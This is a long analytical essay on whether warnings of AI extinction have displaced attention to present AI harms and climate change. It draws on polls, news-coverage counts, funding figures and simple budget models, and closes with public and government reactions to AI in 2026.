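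Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and other international processes could deal better with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local problems such as air pollution. But a summit's agenda can also influence what ministers and journalists consider important, so the choice may have had effects after the summit ended.

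Critics of extinction talk didn't lose their funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League \$570,000 over five years, or about \$114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave another \$1.33 million over three years, or about \$443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute went from \$1 million over three years to \$1.1 million over two. In November ten American foundations promised more than \$200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August grants may reflect views formed before the statement came out.

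Google searches show a similar pattern. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 to late 2023, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and somewhat fewer about copyright. It had no clear link to searches for most of the other critics, organisations and harms. The model assumes that nothing besides general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe for a period with so much AI news.

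This evidence covers only about half a year, and growth doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories on AI in one year, 50 of them about present harms. The next year it ran 400, with 120 about present harms and 150 about extinction. Coverage of present harms more than doubled. But if half of the extinction stories would otherwise have been about present harms, there would have been 195 stories on present harms, so both sides could describe the coverage accurately and still disagree.

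*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides newer data on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after the statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. So Google users never had enough interest in extinction for it to displace other concerns, and a present harm led them to look up regulation.

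### What moves people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so they couldn't rate every danger highly.

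Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children came second and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18–24-year-olds.

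The test ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. It also didn't require anyone to sign anything. Wording affected the results too. One odd message, about an AI therapist that makes a patient doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, while the other two messages on that theme came out neutral. Jobs were the winning theme, but although people in focus groups cared about jobs, they seldom connected them with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

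Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They didn't test these explanations, and they acknowledge a possible counterexample. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war, affected opinion and policy. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but then the obstacle is the danger's unfamiliarity, and AI is becoming more familiar every year.

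All four researchers work for campaign or policy organisations and fear extinction themselves. They recommend talking about jobs and children partly because it could create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Gebru suspects almost the reverse, that companies use talk of extinction to avoid action on present harms.

An issue that voters care little about can still get a lot of attention at conferences and in the press. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, it is more likely to do so among officials, editors and donors than among the public, but the evidence is thinnest for those groups.

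### Dividing a budget

Even if talk of extinction distracted nobody, someone would still have to decide how much money to spend on extinction risk and how much on present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. We can care about both, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other unless a single measure helps with both.

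A simple model shows what caring about both might mean. A government has 100 million to spend, $x$ on preventing extinction and $y$ on present harms, and considers extinction three times as important. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, in that each doubling adds the same benefit as the last:

$$V = 3\ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 100$$

The best split is the one where the last million does equal good on both sides. An extra million is worth $3/x$ on one and $1/y$ on the other, so

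$$\frac{3}{x} = \frac{1}{y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 3y \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 75,\; y = 25$$

The more important cause gets a larger share, but not all of the money. If returns didn't diminish, so that $V = 3x + y$, it would get all 100. People who treat any money for the other side as wasted are in effect assuming this second formula.

The split applies to society's total spending, not to each donor's. If others already spend 90 million on present harms and a foundation has 100 million to add, the ideal division of the 190 million is 142.5 million for preventing extinction and 47.5 million for present harms. Present harms already receive more than their share, so the foundation should give everything to preventing extinction. If others had spent the 90 million on preventing extinction instead, the foundation should give 47.5 million to present harms and the rest to preventing extinction.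 A donor who funds only one cause therefore needn't think the other is unimportant.

### Uncertain odds

Even with diminishing returns, present harms get only a small share if the weight on extinction is large enough. If the weight is $w$ instead of 3, extinction's share is $w/(w+1)$, or about 99% for a weight of 100. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much weight to give extinction.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the case for extinction risk is right, and that if it is, spending on that risk matters 300 times as much as spending on present harms. The expected weight is 3, and work on extinction risk again gets 75 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the weight falls to 0.3 and that work gets 23 million. Nobody can confidently tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance here, yet more than half the budget depends on the difference.

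Jecker and colleagues ask what exactly the odds of extinction are. They quote Yudkowsky, who believes the risk is very high, as admitting that there are no actuarial statistics for AI as there are for asteroids. In a survey Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the probability of an outcome like human extinction at 5%, but that is an opinion about something that has never happened.

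This is a good objection to precise budgets but a weaker argument for spending nothing, because unknown odds may be higher than the critics think. The weight a risk deserves also depends on whether anyone knows how to prevent it. A likely catastrophe that nobody knew how to prevent would deserve little money beyond research into prevention, while many present harms have known remedies, such as testing hiring software for bias before anyone uses it.

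### Who bears the harm

The formula adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. Jecker says in the University of Washington's press release that most people in the technology industry needn't fear that a sexist or ableist algorithm will deny them a job or a loan, so the people who set the weights seldom suffer the harm themselves. Jecker and colleagues also mention Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access and the average household generates no digital data, so AI systems learn almost nothing about its needs.

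They argue partly against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They answer that people who never exist aren't wronged by not existing, and they draw on the African ethic of ubuntu, which permits some partiality towards people alive now. These replies have less force if the catastrophe could happen within a few decades, because extinction would then kill people who are alive today, including the poor.

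The remaining argument is about fairness. If society lets some people be wrongly refused parole or medical care so that everyone can be a little safer, it places the burden of everyone else's safety on them. One way to respect this is to guarantee a minimum for present harms before applying any formula. In the example, a minimum of 40 million would change the split from 75–25 to 60–40. By the government's own formula, that is about as bad as losing 5% of the budget. A government that was sure extinction mattered three times as much could therefore be fair with little loss, but at a weight of 100 the same minimum would be about as bad as losing 40% of the budget.

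### Remedies that serve both

If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk, reducing present harms also makes a collapse less likely, which is another reason not to treat the two causes as rivals. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that harms from existing AI could magnify other existential risks. Misinformation is one way this could happen, since conspiracy theories, as Jecker and colleagues observe, can help infectious diseases spread and make a global pandemic more likely. Nobody has estimated how large these effects are, and the 2022 paper calls itself only a first step.

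Joint remedies can be worth the money even if their effects aren't very large. Suppose each million spent on a joint remedy does as much for each cause as 700,000 spent on that cause alone. The best plan is then to spend about 83 million on joint remedies and 17 million on work that only helps prevent extinction.

| Plan | Equivalent spending on extinction | Equivalent spending on present harms |
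|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 75 million | 25 million |
| Mostly joint remedies | 75 million | 58 million |

Extinction risk loses nothing, and present harms get more than twice as much. In this model, joint remedies are worth funding if they are more than half as effective for each cause as specialised work.

Work on present harms may not be enough. Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that it is, on the grounds that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as greed, carelessness and bad regulation, which we have reason to correct anyway. They reply that without studying the worst scenarios we may not know which failings matter most. Richards and colleagues argue more modestly that present concerns can bring together people with different aims. That seems right as a political strategy, even if it leaves some dangers unaddressed.

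Some remedies for present harms could speed up a gradual loss of control. If a regulator made the insurer's claims system perfectly fair, customers would have less reason to complain, and the company would have less reason to keep anyone who could settle a claim without the system. By contrast, a right to have a person reconsider any refused claim would help customers whom the system had wrongly turned down this year, and the insurer would have to keep employing people who knew how to settle claims.

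## Has AI drawn attention away from climate change?

People who campaign against biased AI and people who fear that AI could cause human extinction can sometimes support the same law, such as a right to have a person review a claim that an AI system refused. Climate campaigners share fewer remedies with either group, so if attention is limited, they may have more to lose from the rise of AI.

### Which danger is more urgent?

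In 2023 Richards and colleagues predicted that making extinction by AI a global priority would distract people from climate change. They reasoned partly that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects at a time. They compared the risk from AI to that of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, which societies spend little on preventing because the money would have to come from more pressing problems such as climate change.

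In May 2023, a few weeks before the statement on extinction, Geoffrey Hinton took nearly the opposite view. He told Reuters that he didn't want to devalue climate change, but that AI "might end up being more urgent". His reason had as much to do with remedies as with timing. People know they can limit climate change by no longer burning carbon, but it wasn't clear to him what they should do about AI.

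Others base their case mainly on timing. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points?* uses forecasts for a strong form of AGI, one that could pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car with robotic limbs. It argues that AI safety should take priority if such AI is likely to arrive before the tipping points and is either very dangerous or able to make climate change much easier to deal with. The essay acknowledges that climate change could still do massive damage if AGI comes late.

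This argument works best if the main danger from climate change lies beyond some future threshold. But much of the damage builds up gradually. At current rates, carbon dioxide emissions add roughly 0.2 °C of warming per decade, and most of that warming lasts for centuries. If the world spent ten years dealing with AI first, it would end up with this lasting warming even if it crossed no tipping point in that time.

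The dispute revived in autumn 2026, after what *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (Bremmer, 2026) calls a wave of AI doomsday rhetoric. *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (Prideaux, 2026) describes a community gathering a few weeks after floods killed hundreds of people in Nepal and Tibet. Some people there probably hadn't heard of the floods. Others were crowding around a phone to look at a meme that gave AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Prideaux complains that people find an imagined apocalypse more captivating than a real one. However, distant floods also dropped out of the news quickly before people were talking about AI.

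Some people who work on the climate have shifted their attention to AI. In *A runaway AI tech crisis forecasts a grim future for humans*, a campaigner writing for the Australian group Vote Climate One describes putting all their energy into the climate crisis from 2015 until April 2025, when a trial of an AI writing assistant showed them how fast the technology was developing. This does look like crowding out, at least for one person. In *Is AI digital coal?*, Steffen (2026) treats AI as a crisis in its own right and asks whether climate forecasters' methods could help people live through it, which looks more like using work on one problem to help with another.

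### What the rankings measure

Much of the evidence that AI has overtaken climate change comes from surveys that rank risks. For AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), which covers the next five to ten years, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. Respondents ranked 20 risks by their potential impact on society. "AI and big data" rose from fourth place to first among experts and from seventh to second among the public, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). Climate change fell to second among experts but stayed first among the public, in every age group.

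*Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), from the insurer AXA, describes its experts as insurance specialists from the company and its professional networks. They know a lot about risk, but they aren't a sample of climate scientists or AI researchers. The list of risks also shrank from 25 entries in 2025 to 20 in 2026, and one of the 20 was new. A risk can climb a few places when the organisers merge or drop others, though that is unlikely to explain all of AI's rise.

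The category "AI and big data" is also broad, and someone who ranks it first may be thinking of privacy, job losses, biased pricing or fake videos. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, 54% said it was emerging rapidly and only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it, but neither figure measures how many of them fear extinction.

The United Nations surveyed 1,300 "stakeholders" in 155 countries for its 2026 *Global Risk Report*. Inaction on climate change still ranked as the most important of 28 risks, although environmental risks as a group were rated slightly less important than before. Concern about AI and other new technologies rose sharply, including concern that they would concentrate power, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to sudden extinction. Concern about new pandemics and other biological risks fell the most, but even this fall may have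 had nothing to do with AI, because the memory of COVID-19 was fading anyway.

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts assessed 33 risks over three periods. They ranked conflict over trade and sanctions as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, followed by armed conflict between or within states and then extreme weather. For the two years to 2028, they ranked extreme weather fourth and harm from AI 30th. For the ten years to 2036, they ranked extreme weather first and harm from AI fifth. An expert can therefore consider climate change the greater long-term danger and still rank something else first this year.

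For the two longer periods, the experts rated the severity of each risk separately, so a higher rating for one risk did not require a lower rating for another. Their two-year ratings of all the environmental risks still fell from the year before, which is better evidence of declining concern than a drop in the ranking. But AI is unlikely to have caused the decline, since it ranked only 30th, while trade disputes and war were at or near the top. The experts answered in August and September 2025, a year before the doomsday wave that Bremmer describes.

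### Losing first place without losing concern

A hypothetical example shows why a ranking of concerns can't establish that AI has crowded out climate change. Suppose that 60 of 100 people worry about climate change and 40 worry about AI, including 20 who worry about both. A year later, the same 60 people worry about climate change, but 65 now worry about AI, including 40 who worry about both. The last two rows of the table show the results if a pollster lets each person name only one top concern and those who worry about both split evenly.

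| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 60 | 60 |
| Worried about AI | 40 | 65 |
| Name climate change as their top concern | 50 | 40 |
| Name AI as their top concern | 30 | 45 |

Climate change loses first place on both measures, and on the second it seems to lose a fifth of its supporters, but nobody has become less worried about it. The loss on the second measure might still matter, for instance if a government dealt only with whatever ranked first.

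Climate change can also keep its rank while concern about it falls. If worry about climate change had fallen from 60 to 50 while worry about AI rose from 30 to 45, climate change would still have ranked first. So the AXA results don't show that concern about the climate held up among the public or that it fell among experts.

AXA also asks people whether they feel vulnerable to climate change in their daily lives. In 2024, 77% of those who ranked it among their top five risks said yes, up from 73% the year before, according to Claims Journal (2024). The 2026 figure for the public was 76%. These figures don't suggest a collapse in concern, but if AXA asks the question only of people who rank climate change highly, the figures leave out anyone who has stopped doing so.

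### Are people less worried about the climate?

Polls that ask about climate change alone, and repeat the question over the years, measure worry better. About two-thirds of Americans say they are worried about climate change, and Yale University's surveys have found that this share held steady while other subjects dominated the news. These findings come from a June 2026 *Guardian* article quoted in *It reads like satire* (2026), by the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder. The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025), which covers eight countries, describes public views and engagement as stagnant.

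Europe may be different. Kulikova and Boykoff (2026) point out in *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs* that 85% of people in the European Union still considered climate change a serious problem in 2025. But EU polling had put the figure at 93% in 2023, so concern fell slightly from a very high level. The fall came while AI was becoming prominent, but also during the war in Ukraine, a steep rise in living costs and a political backlash against environmental rules.

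Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale research, said in the *Guardian* article that other issues had "leapfrogged" over climate change. His example was the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which drove up oil prices in 2026. He also described a "spiral of climate silence", in which people hear less about the subject and so talk about it less. Richards and colleagues also thought that people would take cues from each other about what deserves attention, though here the cue is other people's silence. Covering Climate Now's *A burning house, a quiet media, a silenced majority* (2026) cites research finding that 80–89% of the world's people want their governments to do more about the climate, although most of them don't realise they are a majority.

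Worry about climate change has therefore changed much less than the issue's rank among other concerns, as happened during the pandemic. Researchers could test whether warnings about AI reduce that worry by repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on extinction headlines with questions about climate change instead of bias.

### A large fall in news coverage

MeCCO tracks 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. It found 14% less coverage of climate change in 2025 than in 2024, according to CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). *Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025 despite increased reader interest* (2026) reports that this left coverage 38% below its 2021 peak. Together, these figures imply that coverage in 2024 was already about 28% below the peak.

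Newspaper coverage continued to fall in 2026, but the gap with 2025 later narrowed. The table compares worldwide coverage in each month with the same month of 2025.

| Month in 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| February | −31% |
| March | −38% |
| April | −33% |
| May | −28% |
| June | −13% |
| July | −9% |
| August | −2% |

AI has received much more news coverage than climate change. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that about 10% of stories between January 2025 and June 2026 mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. But this gap doesn't show that AI took coverage away from climate change.

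The timing only partly fits. Climate coverage peaked in the autumn of 2021, about a year before the launch of ChatGPT, so something else must have started the decline. AI became a major news subject in 2023 and could have contributed from then on. But in Simon's data, AI's share of stories stayed close to 10% from the start of 2025, which doesn't easily explain why MeCCO's count of climate coverage for the first half of 2026 was almost a third lower than a year earlier. The doomsday wave of September 2026 may have affected climate coverage later, but it can't have caused this drop, which was steepest in March.

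The size of the fall is also hard to attribute to AI alone. In a set of 248 American online outlets, the share of stories mentioning climate change fell from 3.4% in October 2021 to just under 1% in January 2026, according to FAIR's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026), a study by an American media watchdog. Suppose AI went from nothing to 10% of all stories and took space from every other subject in proportion. The climate's share would then have fallen only to

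$$3.4\% \times 0.9 \approx 3.1\%$$

For AI to explain the rest, it would have had to displace climate stories far more than stories about football or crime. This could have happened, since a newspaper with one science reporter may have moved her from climate to AI, and readers who like one subject may well like the other. A researcher could use Eisensee and Strömberg's method to check whether climate coverage drops in weeks when an AI company happens to release an important model.

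MeCCO's counts may also miss some climate stories. James Painter of the Reuters Institute, quoted in the journalism newsletter reportearth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, thinks British coverage really has fallen. But he warns that many recent stories are about the dispute over Britain's "net zero" target for 2050 and may never use the words "climate change" or "global warming", which MeCCO searches for.

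### War, politics and layoffs

Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, explained the 2025 decline in climate coverage without mentioning AI. He blamed shrinking newsrooms, the volume of news from the Trump administration, editors' sense that readers were tired of the subject, and journalists' reluctance to link disasters to climate change because the science is politicised. He did say that news space is finite, so he accepts that other stories can crowd out climate coverage.

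American politics probably accounts for the largest share of the recent fall in climate coverage. The Nation (2026) dates the change in newsroom priorities to the run-up to the 2024 election, when the moderators of a presidential debate asked only one question about climate change, near the end. FAIR found almost 32% fewer climate stories in 2025 than in 2024. The average share of stories about climate fell from 2.4% for the year 2021 to 1.3% for 2025. If the outlets published about as many stories overall in 2024 as in 2025, the share in 2024 was about 1.9%, so roughly half of that fall came in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term.

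War fits the 2026 figures better than AI does. The deepest drop came in March, during the fighting with Iran that gave MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) its title. Coverage then recovered as record heat and drought spread across Europe. In August, newspapers in the European Union published a third more on climate change than a year earlier, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). Evidently a visible disaster could still get climate change back into the papers even with AI around, as focusing events have often done for slow dangers.

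Layoffs may do more lasting damage, because a newsroom without climate reporters can't cover the next heatwave as well. Grist reported in March 2026 that CBS had laid off most of its climate team after a merger and a change of editor. The *Washington Post* had dismissed most of its team in February. The *New York Times* published 646 articles mentioning climate change in October 2021 and 221 in January 2026, a fall of 66%. AI may have contributed indirectly to the industry's troubles, since people who get their answers from a chatbot visit fewer news sites. That would reduce climate coverage whether or not anyone had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

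### Is AI safety taking climate money?

The sums involved are so different that AI could hardly have displaced much climate spending. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, estimates that governments, companies and households invested about \$1.9 trillion in addressing climate change in 2023, up from the year before. Most of this went to things like solar farms and electric cars, which buyers expected to pay off, so it responds more to prices than to public concern.

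Philanthropy is a fairer comparison, because a donor can choose freely between the two causes. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave between \$9.3 billion and \$15.8 billion to cut emissions in 2023, again more than the year before. Estimates of donations for AI safety around that time are on the order of \$100 million a year. Even if all of this money would otherwise have gone to climate work, climate work would have lost only about 1% of its donations. If AI safety donations have since grown tenfold, to \$1 billion a year, the largest possible loss is about 11% of the lower climate estimate. The true loss is probably much smaller, since many of the biggest donors to AI safety never gave much to the climate.

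Even if the total loss is small, particular organisations could still be badly hurt. Some climate groups depend on a few technology billionaires, who are more likely than most donors to become interested in AI. In the best-known recent retreat from climate work, however, Bill Gates turned towards health and poverty rather than AI. He cut staff at Breakthrough Energy, his climate organisation, in 2025, and that October he called for more attention to those two causes as aid budgets shrank.

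Public climate finance for poorer countries has come under pressure from rearmament. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut foreign aid, which pays for much of its climate finance, from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to spend more on defence. The UN climate talks in November 2026 ran into overtime with governments still at odds over finance and fossil fuels, according to BusinessGreen. That deadlock can be explained without any competition from spending on AI safety.

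Far more money goes into building AI than into making it safe, so it is more plausible that building AI competes with climate projects for funding. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and some of their investors might otherwise have financed wind farms or batteries. These investors are choosing AI because they expect it to make money. If AI is drawing capital away from climate projects, enthusiasm about the technology is a more likely reason than fear of it.

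### Where the two issues meet

Data centres use a lot of electricity, so the subjects of AI and climate change overlap. In 2023, Richards and colleagues called the emissions from AI "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole, and thought better efficiency might keep them small. They also noted that people would decide whether to build the data centres. The International Energy Agency later estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. That is still a small share, but the growth is concentrated in a few regions, where utilities have to supply the power quickly.

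Growth on this scale can help or hurt clean energy. May 2026 was the first month in which solar power produced more American electricity than coal. The *Los Angeles Times*, in an article MeCCO quotes, linked the demand for solar partly to the rush to supply AI data centres, because developers want power that is cheap and quick to install. But BusinessGreen reports that Meta, which is building a 1,000-acre AI data centre in Texas, is reconsidering the timetable for its 2030 net-zero goal.

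News outlets seldom make the connection. Simon found that only about 0.05% of stories mentioned both AI and climate change. If journalists had chosen the two subjects independently, the overlap would have been

$$10\% \times 2\% = 0.2\%$$

or four times as high. Stories about one subject seem to leave out the other, so the publicity AI gets does little for climate change even where it could.

Politics may tie concern about AI to concern about climate change. *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (Gearino, 2026) reports that President Trump called worries about both global warming and AI a "hoax" in September 2026, as New York's Climate Week approached. If other politicians do the same, voters may come to treat the two dangers as a single political issue. People who already fear one would then be more likely to fear the other, but the president's admirers would take both less seriously.

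Because both problems involve data centres, some measures could help with both, though each has limits. Requiring data centres to bring their own clean power would cut emissions but would not change what the AI does. Limiting how many data centres companies can build would slow both AI and its demand for electricity, unless the companies built elsewhere. Residents who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills may be helping both causes unintentionally.

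## How have the public and governments responded to AI risk so far?

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted in local ballot measures on whether to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are evidence against the view that people will stand by while AI grows.

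### A vote about electricity bills

Opponents of the data centres talked mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. In an earlier Politico survey, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people said they would support a new data centre in their area and 28% said they would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added \$5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added \$50. More people named electricity costs (29%) than job losses (21%) as their biggest concern about AI.

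Public opinion on data centres had changed quickly, from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, according to three separate trackers cited by Fortune (2026). The votes followed about eight months later, a much shorter delay than the four or seven years in the earlier example of a country that automates its administration. But data centres are unusually easy to oppose, because their cost appears on a monthly bill, everyone can see the buildings, and a town can refuse one without consulting other towns. People would not see a similar charge on their bills if AI gradually took over decisions at the ministry of finance.

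### Worry rose early, then levelled off

Measuring whether concern has kept pace with AI requires poll questions that have been repeated for years, which are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The table shows two such series. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. YouGov asks how concerned they are that AI will end the human race.

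| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Same, adults under 30 (Pew) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | |

The figures in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* jumped in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and the overall figure has hardly moved since. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubled every seven months, it grew about 30-fold over those three years. People would respond this way if they judged the present against the recent past, as they seem to do with the weather. But the survey may miss some of the change because people report only which feeling is stronger, so someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and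 is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

Most young adults use chatbots, yet their concern about AI has kept rising, which doesn't fit the idea that people simply get used to it. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports more worry that AI is moving too fast and a sharp rise, driven by young adults, in the share who expect it to harm the environment and schools.

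Concern about extinction took a different course. YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned in April 2023, shortly after thousands of experts had called for a pause in AI development. The share was slightly lower in YouGov's November poll and lower still in its 2024 poll, then rose again during 2025. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern has grown from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but has barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

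### What does "concerned" mean?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The wording of a poll still makes a large difference to its results. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it, as 37% did in Pew's. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for, because these can be badly wrong. One of them found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3%. YouGov's panel is largely of this kind, so its polls are probably more reliable for showing how opinion changes over time than for measuring how many people hold a view.

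Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a figure ten points lower from a different poll. Quinnipiac's question was about what AI "could potentially" do, and people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely. Another poll that summer found that only 27% of voters thought AI was *likely* to cause human extinction.

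These questions mostly concern the decisive path. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Neither option covers a gradual loss of human influence in which nobody intends harm and every system works.

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken in late September, comes closer. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The people who answered may have been picturing a rogue machine, so their support may not amount to a mandate to prevent gradual disempowerment. The insurer's managers could have described their claims system as under human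 control until nobody could do without it.

### Concerned, but voting on something else

The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to this. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and also put AI in. As a share of everyone who expected extinction, that is

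$$\frac{27 - 25}{27} \approx 7\%$$

or nearly the same as the 6% of voters in general. Rounding makes the figure rough, but it can't be much above 10%.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see it in their own lives. He compares it to ending the constitutional right to abortion, which polls had shown was unpopular, but how much it would hurt the Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. A colleague of his worries that only a crisis will make AI matter to voters in the same way.

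Voters may also doubt that politicians can help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Someone who fears extinction but thinks neither party would prevent it might reasonably vote on another issue, such as food prices. AI also has to compete with other issues for a place in voters' top two. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* survey in September 2026, 31% of Americans named an economic issue as the country's biggest problem.

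The public is concerned enough about AI to accept regulation but gives the issue low priority, so politicians who do nothing can expect few voters to punish them for it.

### The September alarm

That same month, a researcher's resignation made the risk of human extinction from AI a major news story. Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for three years on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he accused the companies, in a post on X, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

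The post had more than 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and more than 150 million a day later, according to Forlini (2026). Within about a week, US Senator Chris Van Hollen was calling for mandatory safeguards and testing.

Ball finds the reaction odd because none of this was new, and suggests that the post set off unease about AI that had already been growing. Fortune gives a similar explanation for why it spread. When two prominent safety researchers left OpenAI in May 2024, there was hardly any organised opposition to data centres, and much of the public saw trouble at the company as an internal matter. By September 2026, many people already had a grievance against AI, which had prepared them to react.

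Yudkowsky had argued that there would never be a fire alarm for powerful AI. Coxon's post came closer to one than anything before it, since everyone who saw it could also see that millions of others had. But it didn't tell people what to do, as Forlini complained. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026), who supports regulating AI, found it strange that the alarm was about AI rather than weak defences against engineered viruses or nuclear war, which would cause many of the imagined deaths.

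The alarm was also about a sudden catastrophe. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay had described humanity "going out with a whimper", but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk.

### How long does a surge last?

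The previous wave of talk about extinction, in 2023, faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from March 2026, says that people "moved on" and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Worry faded much less than talk did, with YouGov's figure falling by only seven points between April 2023 and 2024. Worry about the climate followed a similar pattern during the pandemic.

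It's harder to say how long the 2026 wave lasted. View counts only go up, so they can't show when people lost interest. Simon's count of news stories ends in June 2026, and Trippenbach and colleagues' Google search data end in 2025. A daily count of stories and searches about extinction from September onwards would show how long it lasted.

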